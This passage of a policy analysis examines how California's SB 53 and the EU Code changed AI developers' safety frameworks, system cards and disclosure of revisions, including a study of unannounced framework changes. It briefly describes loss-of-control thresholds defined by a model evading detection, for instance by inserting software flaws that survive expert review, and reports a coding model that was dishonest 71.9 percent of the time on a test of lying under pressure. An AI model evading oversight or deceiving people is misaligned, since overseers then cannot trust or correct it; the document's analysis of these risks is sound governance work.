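Companies also had time to prepare. Bommasani and colleagues released a draft of their recommendations for California in March 2025, six months before SB 53 became law. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, matching one of the risks in the EU's Code. A comparison of 2025 with 2026 will understate the law's benefits if companies improved their documents before the duties began, and its costs if they removed promises before those promises became binding.

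The laws may also move information out of public view. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* reviewed what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, and warns that recent laws and pledges increasingly favour private disclosure. A developer could send the AI Office a detailed Model Report and still lose points on a public index.

Comparing groups of companies can remove some of these problems. In the 2025 transparency index, the eight companies that had signed at least part of the Code averaged 45, and the five that had not averaged 33.8. Wan and colleagues do not attribute this 11.2-point gap to the Code, because the Code appeared midway through their work and nobody could yet enforce the rules. IBM also accounts for much of the gap, which is only about 4 points without it.

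Checking instead whether the gap between signatories and non-signatories grows after the duties begin could mislead researchers, because the two groups were already moving apart. Between 2024 and 2025, the seven signatories with scores in both years fell by about 2 points on average, while the two non-signatories, AI21 Labs and Meta, fell by 19. If this trend continued, researchers could wrongly attribute it to the Code. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that intend to become more secretive have good reason not to.

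Comparing companies that SB 53 covers with those it does not would avoid this problem, since companies do not choose whether the law applies to them. The computing threshold is hard to use for this comparison because only IBM and Writer told the index team how much computing power they had used for training. The $500 million revenue threshold is easier to observe, but few developers are on either side of it, and those with less revenue also have fewer staff to write reports.

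The most promising comparison is between disclosures the law requires and those it doesn't, within the same company. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to disclose their energy use or the sources of their training data. Suppose the share of indicators that covered developers satisfied rose from 40 to 65 percent on required items after the law took effect, and from 30 to 40 percent on other items. Stronger public pressure could explain a 10-point rise in both groups, which would leave 15 points attributable to the law.

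This estimate would be too high if companies had also cut material that the law does not require. If such cuts had lowered the score on other items by 5 points, that score would have risen by 15 points without them, and the law would account for only 10 points. The method also works badly for stronger models, because developers have more to report about their catastrophic risk but not about their energy use.

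Yes-or-no indicators can also miss a loss of detail in the leading developers' disclosures. Anthropic and OpenAI already earn most of the points on risks and mitigations, and either could keep some of those points while replacing specific text with vaguer text. To detect that, researchers have to compare the wording, ideally in two documents that the same company wrote at about the same time, one voluntarily and one to satisfy the law.

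## Safety frameworks written to satisfy the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a compliance framework and keep an older, voluntary framework that they describe as their own policy. The compliance frameworks cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary ones, but in several places they commit the companies to less.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes the new document as the company's framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It says the Responsible Scaling Policy will remain voluntary and reflect what Anthropic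 considers best practice, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the rules.

OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It designed the framework to meet "the baseline legal requirements of various frontier AI laws". It also kept its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

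Until May, the Preparedness Framework was the only framework OpenAI had published, so when a watchdog group accused the company in February of breaking its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) could describe those commitments as legally binding. OpenAI has since named the framework it published in May as the one California requires, so a prosecutor would now probably examine that framework first.

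In Europe, the Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI wrote under the Code. OpenAI therefore appears to have a third framework, which goes to the AI Office but is not public.

### Which developers keep two frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks that METR had counted. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had separate compliance frameworks. The table shows the seven largest American developers in the collection that build general-purpose chatbots or sell access to general-purpose models.

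| Developer | Frameworks | First version | New versions from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two | September 2023 | Compliance framework in December 2025, with three later versions; voluntary policy rewritten in February 2026, with four later versions |
| OpenAI | Two | December 2023 | Compliance framework in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | One | May 2024 | April 2026 |
| Meta | One | February 2025 | April 2026, under a new name |
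| Microsoft | One | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | One | February 2025 | None |
| xAI | One | February 2025 (draft) | December 2025 and June 2026 |

All twelve developers had published a first version or a draft of their safety framework by 17 February 2025, before the EU's duties began and before California passed its law. The laws may have led other companies to publish their first framework, but for these twelve they could change only what the frameworks contained.

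### OpenAI's two frameworks compared

OpenAI used the same biological and chemical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats these definitions almost word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3, so they did not become vaguer under the legal duty.

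OpenAI changed much more of what follows when a model crosses a threshold.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical; cyber offence; loss of control |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Not after it reaches High, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Not while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
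| Developing a dangerous model | Security controls from High; further safeguards from Critical, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable; no safeguards tied to a tier |
| Testing by outsiders | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |
| A rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards | No such clause |

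Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a threshold must have safeguards. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework does not state which protections a model needs at each tier. It describes the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A company may well need judgement to make that decision, since test results can conflict, but outsiders would find it difficult to show that OpenAI had judged wrongly.

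The compliance framework also covers internal use more narrowly than California's list of subjects might suggest. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. It does not seem to cover an employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies OpenAI's choice of safeguards, its response to incidents, and its updates to its Model Reports and the framework. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, and their work "may" include independent testing. Readers therefore cannot tell when OpenAI would consider a safeguard or an outside test unnecessary.

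The law did not cause all of this hedging. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation in the April 2025 version, which OpenAI published before any of the legal duties began.

A compliance framework could make firmer promises. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that must follow the Code and SB 53, and it marks which rule each passage comes from. Its hypothetical developer gives outside evaluators access to its most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. An earlier draft set a cyber threshold at a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR says it does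 not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR can make firm promises more easily than OpenAI because no prosecutor will enforce them against it.

OpenAI's compliance framework is stronger than its voluntary one in two respects. It has no clause that lets the company relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. It also adds thresholds for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework addresses mainly through AI self-improvement. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do the work of an expert on complex, sustained tasks and reliably avoid detection, for example by inserting software flaws that survive expert review. Evaluators could test for these abilities. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but it probably would not have published them in this form if the Code did not name loss of control as a risk.

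### Harmful manipulation

The Code also names harmful manipulation, which includes using AI to run influence campaigns or interfere in elections. The Preparedness Framework has no category for it, as METR's list of the risks in the April 2025 version shows. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics have pointed out that OpenAI dropped manipulation from an earlier version.

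OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists four systemic risks. Its chapter on risk tiers has a table for each of three, but does not define a tier for the fourth, manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

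OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. This is reasonable because the harm from an influence campaign depends on how many accounts are involved and whom they reach, and testing a single model would reveal little about either. OpenAI may be able to see patterns across its users that no such test could show.

But the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI may have done this in the full framework it prepared for the AI Office. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI left a threshold out of the summary or never set one.

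The legal duty made OpenAI's disclosure about manipulation somewhat more informative. The Preparedness Framework does not describe how OpenAI handles manipulation, while the compliance framework shows that OpenAI recognises the risk, has no published threshold for it, and relies mainly on monitoring. Few readers would have assumed all of that. However, the section on manipulation commits OpenAI to very little, because no result from a manipulation test could show that the company had violated it.

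OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons similarly. They are part of a risk category in the compliance framework, but none of the tiers mentions them. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

Other developers have also added manipulation to their frameworks. Google DeepMind did so in September 2025, in its only framework. Anthropic added "nascent" tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, almost three months before OpenAI published a framework with no such tiers. Anthropic's voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation, according to the summary it updated in July (Anthropic, 2026).

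### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, manipulation, sabotage and loss of control, and all four kinds of weapon in the Code (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The thresholds in its voluntary policy cover only chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, without explaining why. They suggest Anthropic may have come to consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

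The law may have made the cuts easier. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it wants to keep the policy focused and will deal with further legal requirements in "separate documents". It also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, rather than using SB 53's definition. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage could therefore count as catastrophic under California law but not under the voluntary policy.

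In at least one case, Anthropic changed its legal commitment to match its voluntary policy. According to the compliance framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the framework's threshold for automated research on 24 July 2026 to match version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, which had taken effect 16 days earlier.

Some security commitments became less specific when they moved from Anthropic's voluntary policy to its compliance framework. Version 2.2 of the voluntary policy called for plans to audit the company's security programme. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessment, a review of a sample of its controls, and regular tests by leading outside experts. Zhu could not find this passage in version 3.0 and found its closest counterpart in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that security controls are "regularly tested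 and independently reviewed". California can enforce that statement, but Anthropic could satisfy it with much less work than the audits described in version 2.2 would require.

### How Anthropic divided its voluntary commitments

Version 3.0 also divided the Responsible Scaling Policy itself into Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. A table lists both for each dangerous capability. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It supports the recommendations but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

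For example, a future model might help a team of experts make a biological weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of such a model, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states.

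Anthropic's safety commitments now fall into four levels according to how binding they are, as shown in the table below. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, is a public list of goals.

| Where Anthropic states it | Example | If Anthropic falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Compliance Framework | Regular tests and independent reviews of security controls | California can sue |
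| Company plans in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as current ones | Mainly damage to its reputation |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Ambitious research projects on security | Anthropic reports that it missed a goal |
| Industry-wide recommendations | Protection of model weights against theft by states | No breach, because Anthropic did not commit to it |

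The older policy appeared to promise much more, but Williams and Freund point out that it had an escape clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker promises and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

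Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one company would let less careful competitors set the pace. Williams and Freund also say that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. They think it is better to admit these constraints than to retain promises that the company would not honor in practice. They worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

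### Companies that kept one framework

xAI has only one framework and rewrote it twice within about six months. xAI (2025) released the first rewrite on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with the act. This version contained two numerical limits. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The limit on dishonesty was weak, but outsiders could check it by running the test themselves. xAI also named four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and the organisations that had helped it decide which biological and chemical topics to block.

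The version xAI (2026) issued on 30 June is organised around the EU Code. Its chapters on risk omit the numerical limits and the names of the tests. xAI now applies unspecified "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk. However, it added some commitments, including a promise to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also lists manipulation among its four main risks, but gives subsections only to the other three.

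Parts of xAI's new framework are boilerplate. Two consecutive sentences about the risk that remains after safeguards are identical to sentences OpenAI had published a month earlier. In one of them, both companies commit to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework defines tiers for three categories, but xAI's chapters on risk define none. xAI may have copied OpenAI, or both may have used a common draft.

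xAI may have removed its numbers because it feared liability. It kept them when SB 53 came in, then removed them a month before the AI Office gained the power to impose much larger fines. The Code did not require their removal, since it calls for measurable tiers. But xAI published no explanation, so it may have decided that the tests were poor measures of risk. It may also have given the AI Office more specific criteria than it gave the public.

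Microsoft's revision is better evidence that a legal minimum can lower a voluntary standard. In 2025, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, more often than the yearly review that California and the Code require. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every 12 months and, as Zhu found, said in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".

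Meta's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold. The April 2026 version allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stated this change openly and also added more new commitments than any other developer in the revisions Zhu examined. Google DeepMind's April revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Amazon has not revised its framework, which promises to "apply appropriate safeguards", since February 2025. SB 53 may not require a revision, because Amazon may not have trained a model above the law's computing threshold.

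### Two explanations for separate frameworks

A separate compliance framework may protect a more ambitious voluntary policy. A company whose only framework is legally binding has a reason to delete any promise it might fail to keep, while a company with two can leave those promises in the voluntary one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still includes the rule about Critical models in development. Anthropic's voluntary policy includes a plan, once AI can greatly accelerate research, to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Lawyers would probably advise against putting that plan in a binding document. xAI's missing numbers also fit this explanation, since xAI had no second framework to keep them in.

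Critics can reply that the public then has only the weaker document to enforce. Suppose OpenAI trains a model that meets the Critical definition for biology, uses it only inside the company, and adds no safeguards. This would break the Preparedness Framework, but under the compliance framework OpenAI could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable because nobody outside had access. California's Attorney General could still argue that the Preparedness Framework had misled the public about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. But a misleading statement would probably be harder to prove than a broken promise, and OpenAI could rely on the exception for statements made in good faith.

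Both explanations can be true, but the critics' argument is stronger for OpenAI. Its rule about Critical models is a central commitment with a defined trigger, and OpenAI could have copied it into the compliance framework along with the thresholds. Anthropic's case is less clear. Its security commitments became vaguer when they moved to its legal framework, but Anthropic reduced its promises most within its voluntary policy. Fear of liability does not explain that reduction well, because Anthropic had already named a different document as its legal framework.

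When it published that document, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent developers' commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Two months later, it dropped its implied promise to pause, mainly because of competition. This does not quite contradict the argument, which was about transparency practices such as publishing frameworks and system cards, and Anthropic explained the decision at length. But SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes only to the framework required by the act. Anthropic had already declared the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it could probably have dropped the promise without explanation.

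## How openly developers disclose changes to their frameworks

Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its implied promise to pause, but its explanation omits many of the dozens of other commitments it changed in the same revision. In a September 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured the silent revision rate, the share of material changes to a safety framework that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Across eight revisions by six developers, this rate was 64 percent on a strict reading and 30 percent on a lenient one.

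### What counts as a silent change

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with everything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each was unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document, or new.

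A commitment is any statement that the developer does, will or may do something. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer discloses, or what happens after a given test result. Rewording alone is not material. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not, because the commitment is the same without the example.

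For each material change, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the developer's account alone. The table shows the three possible answers, with examples from Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Code | What the reader would learn | Example from version 3.0 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed, and in which direction | Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training until its security was adequate | 28 |
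| Partially announced | Which area changed, but not how | Anthropic dropped a rule that a large increase in computing power triggers a full assessment | 31 |
| Silent | Nothing | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | 27 |

The strict rate treats partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 0.67
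- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31

Zhu was fairly generous in coding changes as announced. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0, it wrote that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" but never used the word "pause". Zhu still counted the removal of the promise to pause as an announced change, and did the same for the removal of a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances.

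However, Zhu counted only the company's own publications. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also published a detailed personal post about it, and Williams and Freund listed further changes. For example, they noticed that Anthropic had redefined its threshold for automated research, which its announcement does not mention. The old threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which Anthropic had previously used to define a higher threshold. A determined reader could therefore learn more than the rate suggests, at least about a company that attracts this much attention.

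### Results for eight revisions

| New version | Date | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
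| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The table leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four framework revisions between February 2025 and June 2026. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. If the June revision was a material modification under SB 53, xAI should have published a justification by the end of July, but Zhu found none.

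The rates depend partly on how finely the document is divided, because a silent change split into three counts as three. Zhu also grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

Developers that listed their changes had a lower strict rate (61 percent) than those that described them in prose (70 percent), but with only eight revisions this gap could easily be due to chance. Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account, since revisions with more items tended to have lower rates. This evidence is also weak. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items in 2026, for a similar number of material changes, yet they had the highest and lowest strict rates in the table. The correlation also almost disappears after dividing the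 number of items by the number of changes.

A further problem is that only Zhu and several versions of Claude coded the changes. Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, makes Claude. The coders mostly agreed on which changes were material, but agreed much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partially. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, two newer Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes on the three announcement categories, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

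The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that developers clearly announce a minority of their changes therefore seems fairly reliable, but the share they never mention is much less certain.

### Weaker commitments and quieter announcements

Zhu found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure includes the four xAI revisions. It also includes 54 changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu's rules count as weakened. Without them, the share is 70 percent.

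The figure doesn't fully show whether frameworks became weaker overall, because it leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 from Meta. If these count as improvements, slightly more than half of all material changes made the frameworks stronger. Counts alone can't show whether the frameworks became weaker, since losing one promise to pause may matter more than gaining a dozen new procedures. According to Axios, reviewers for the AI Safety Index, who were concerned about pause commitments in particular, described the changes as "moving the goalposts".

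Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The difference was greatest at Google DeepMind, which clearly announced 11 of 17 strengthenings and none of 23 weakenings across its two revisions. In one case, it removed "e.g. 2x" from its definition of how much a model would have to accelerate AI progress to reach a threshold. In its announcement, the company said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

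But the difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, where 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent. Developers mentioned the general area of a change about equally often for weakenings and strengthenings, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened something. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything. The employees who write these accounts may be most interested in the new measures they worked on.

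### Before and after SB 53

Comparing revisions completed before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 is the most relevant way to see what the law changed. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three earlier revisions and 67 percent for the five later ones. If the duty to justify changes had made developers more open, the rate should have fallen.

Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the date had an effect. There are 56 ways to divide them into a group of three and a group of five, and 11 of those produce an increase at least as large as the one Zhu found. If the date had no effect, an increase at least that large would therefore appear about one time in five.

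The two groups also contain different companies. OpenAI appears only before the law, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, appear only after it. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, and Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. For the two companies' changes combined, the rate barely changed, from 61 percent before the law to 63 percent after.

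Some of the later revisions may not have been subject to the duty. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify changes to its voluntary policy, and Naver may not have trained a model large enough for the act to apply. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, a month after the EU's duties began but before SB 53 took effect.

A better test would compare several successive versions of the compliance frameworks themselves. Researchers cannot yet do this for OpenAI, whose framework has had only one version, or for Anthropic, whose earlier versions are missing.

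### Explaining a change and listing it

Zhu's results show why a developer could satisfy the law and still leave readers uninformed. SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications, but a company can justify a revision without listing everything it changed. Microsoft, for example, said it changed its review schedule because of regulation, but did not tell readers that reviews would become less frequent. The Code is more demanding because it requires a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed, but a line about a general theme could arguably meet that requirement too.

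Zhu proposes an enumeration duty that would require developers to list every material change to a commitment, state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, and let readers check the list against the text. An entry in Meta's 2026 changelog shows how short such a disclosure could be. Meta wrote that its measure for the high-risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Readers can immediately see what Meta gave up, whether or not they agree with its reasons.

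Requiring developers to list material changes to their frameworks should add little work, since a developer already has both versions and knows what it meant to change. It would still have to decide which changes were material, and a company that wanted to hide one could call it a clarification. But the requirement could make that claim easier to challenge, because a prosecutor could compare a specific entry with the two texts. A broad statement that a company has updated its approach can't be checked this way.

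Gallagher's more basic objection, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, is that the current laws do nothing to stop companies from weakening commitments that become inconvenient. Listing each change would not stop them either, but it would make the weakening visible, which might deter a company that cares about its reputation.

### Redlines and missing versions

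Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions to the Responsible Scaling Policy. A redline marks every edit between two versions, which makes it the most complete kind of account that any developer in the study has published. No other developer in the study has published one. Zhu did not trace most of the redlined revisions because their silent revision rate is zero by definition.

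Zhu traced one revision of Anthropic's framework, from version 3.0 to 3.1, to see what the redline added. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) described two clarifications, "neither of which significantly change the substance", and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but on the strict reading, Anthropic's prose accounts did not disclose two of them. The case also shows that the bar for "material" is low. Anthropic and Zhu could both be right if the changes altered individual commitments without changing the policy much as a whole.

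Zhu argues that publishing a redline would automatically satisfy a duty to enumerate changes. Redlines work well for small revisions, but they do not show which edits matter or whether the edits weaken anything. A redline of version 3.0, which Anthropic calls "a comprehensive rewrite", would have been much less useful because it would have marked nearly every line. Readers of a rewrite need a list of changes instead. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, and the entry in the version history consists of two short paragraphs and a link to Anthropic's reasoning.

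In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic repeats a commitment from earlier versions to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. This is stricter than SB 53, which allows 30 days. Anthropic also keeps old versions of the policy online. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page archives former safety goals with the original wording and target dates, so readers can check whether the company met a goal or quietly made it easier.

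Anthropic has been less open with its compliance framework, the one document of this kind that California can enforce. The changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the site hosting the framework no longer had the three earlier texts. Readers can see that Anthropic revised its risk tiers for all four categories in March "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but cannot check whether the tiers became stricter or looser. SB 53 requires developers to publish a modified framework but not to keep the old one online, so a requirement to list changes would also need a rule about archiving.

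Some developers have also replaced a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of which only fixed typos or links. But in March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that no longer covered models that were only as capable as the most advanced ones. A citation of "version 1.1" could therefore refer to either document.

### Changes that never reach the text

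The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a tracker called Watchtower that logs edits, including unannounced ones, to AI companies' policies. Watchtower focuses mostly on apparent failures and does not calculate a rate, so it cannot show how common those failures are. It does cover disputes over what a commitment means, which comparing two versions of a policy would miss.

One of these disputes concerns the framework xAI published in August 2025, which ruled out deploying a model that was dishonest more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. This narrowed the commitment without changing the framework's text, so neither a redline nor a complete list of changes would have shown it.

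## System cards, risk reports and training-data summaries under the new duties

The new duties have changed the documents about individual models unevenly. OpenAI published detailed system cards before SB 53 and still does, Meta has begun to publish a separate safety report, and Anthropic has added a kind of report that no law requires. The training-data summaries that California has required since the day SB 53 took effect are mostly vague.

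### Release documents in 2025 and 2026

| Release | Report out on release day | Results of tests for severe risks | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No, followed in April | Not at release | Unchecked |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Named, including METR |
| Meta Llama 4, April 2025 | Model card only | Not at release | Unchecked |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Two pages on their work |
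| xAI Grok 4, July 2025 | No | Not at release | Not at release |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Names suppliers of tests; independent findings unchecked |
| Meta Muse Spark, 2026 | Unchecked | In a separate safety report; contents unchecked | Unchecked |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI flagships, 2026 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

"Unchecked" marks a gap in the evidence, and the company may still have published something. Redactions were also unchecked, as was whether any of the 2026 documents has a section addressing SB 53. A missing section would prove little, since developers can meet the duty through an ordinary system card. Redactions are also limited evidence, because a developer has to describe what it removed from a document, but one that wrote only a brief summary in the first place has nothing to remove.

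Meta's new report is the most visible change. Meta published a model card but no technical report for Llama 4. For Muse Spark, it produced a Safety & Preparedness Report, which is among the documents examined in Saman Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. This fits the prediction that a mandate increases disclosure most at the companies that had disclosed least. However, Meta is only one company, and it was also rewriting its safety framework at about that time.

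Google's documents improved before SB 53 took effect. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google published a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's duties were already in force, and Google had been embarrassed by the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the improvement has at least two plausible causes.

### How much of a card is about risk

System cards can be very long, but their length is a poor guide to their contents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) breaks down the 122-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Tests for the most severe risks took up 36 pages, or about 30 percent. Another 29 pages covered the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intends. The work of outside evaluators took up two pages, though a reader who distrusts Anthropic might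 learn more from these than from the rest of the card.

Short cards can mislead in a different way. OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for GPT-5.2 three weeks before SB 53 took effect. In it, the company described its approach to safety as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so readers needed all three documents to understand the new model. Repeating the earlier text would have made the new card longer but not more informative.

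OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published five weeks after SB 53 took effect, includes many details that readers could not have assumed. OpenAI gave 19 scientists with doctorates a test of 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, and every model it compared scored below their median of 42 percent. On 350 questions about virology experiments, every model beat the median expert score of 22.1 percent. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal as a correct answer, because otherwise a model that declined to help could look less capable than it is.

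OpenAI is fairly open about the weaknesses of its tests. It ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public test of hacking skill because of technical problems, and that test covers only web applications. Its simulated networks lack the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target.

It is hard to credit SB 53 with this detail, because OpenAI organises the results around its voluntary Preparedness Framework and uses several tests from earlier cards. The detail fits the prediction that companies facing the threat of liability would cut promises more than test results, but a single card from a company that already published such results is weak evidence.

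Outsiders may also find the tests hard to repeat. According to the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's table, Anthropic tested hacking ability with 23 private challenges that it developed with the security company Irregular. Keeping the challenges private stops models from learning the answers in training, but readers then have to trust the reported score.

### Whether the tests support the conclusions

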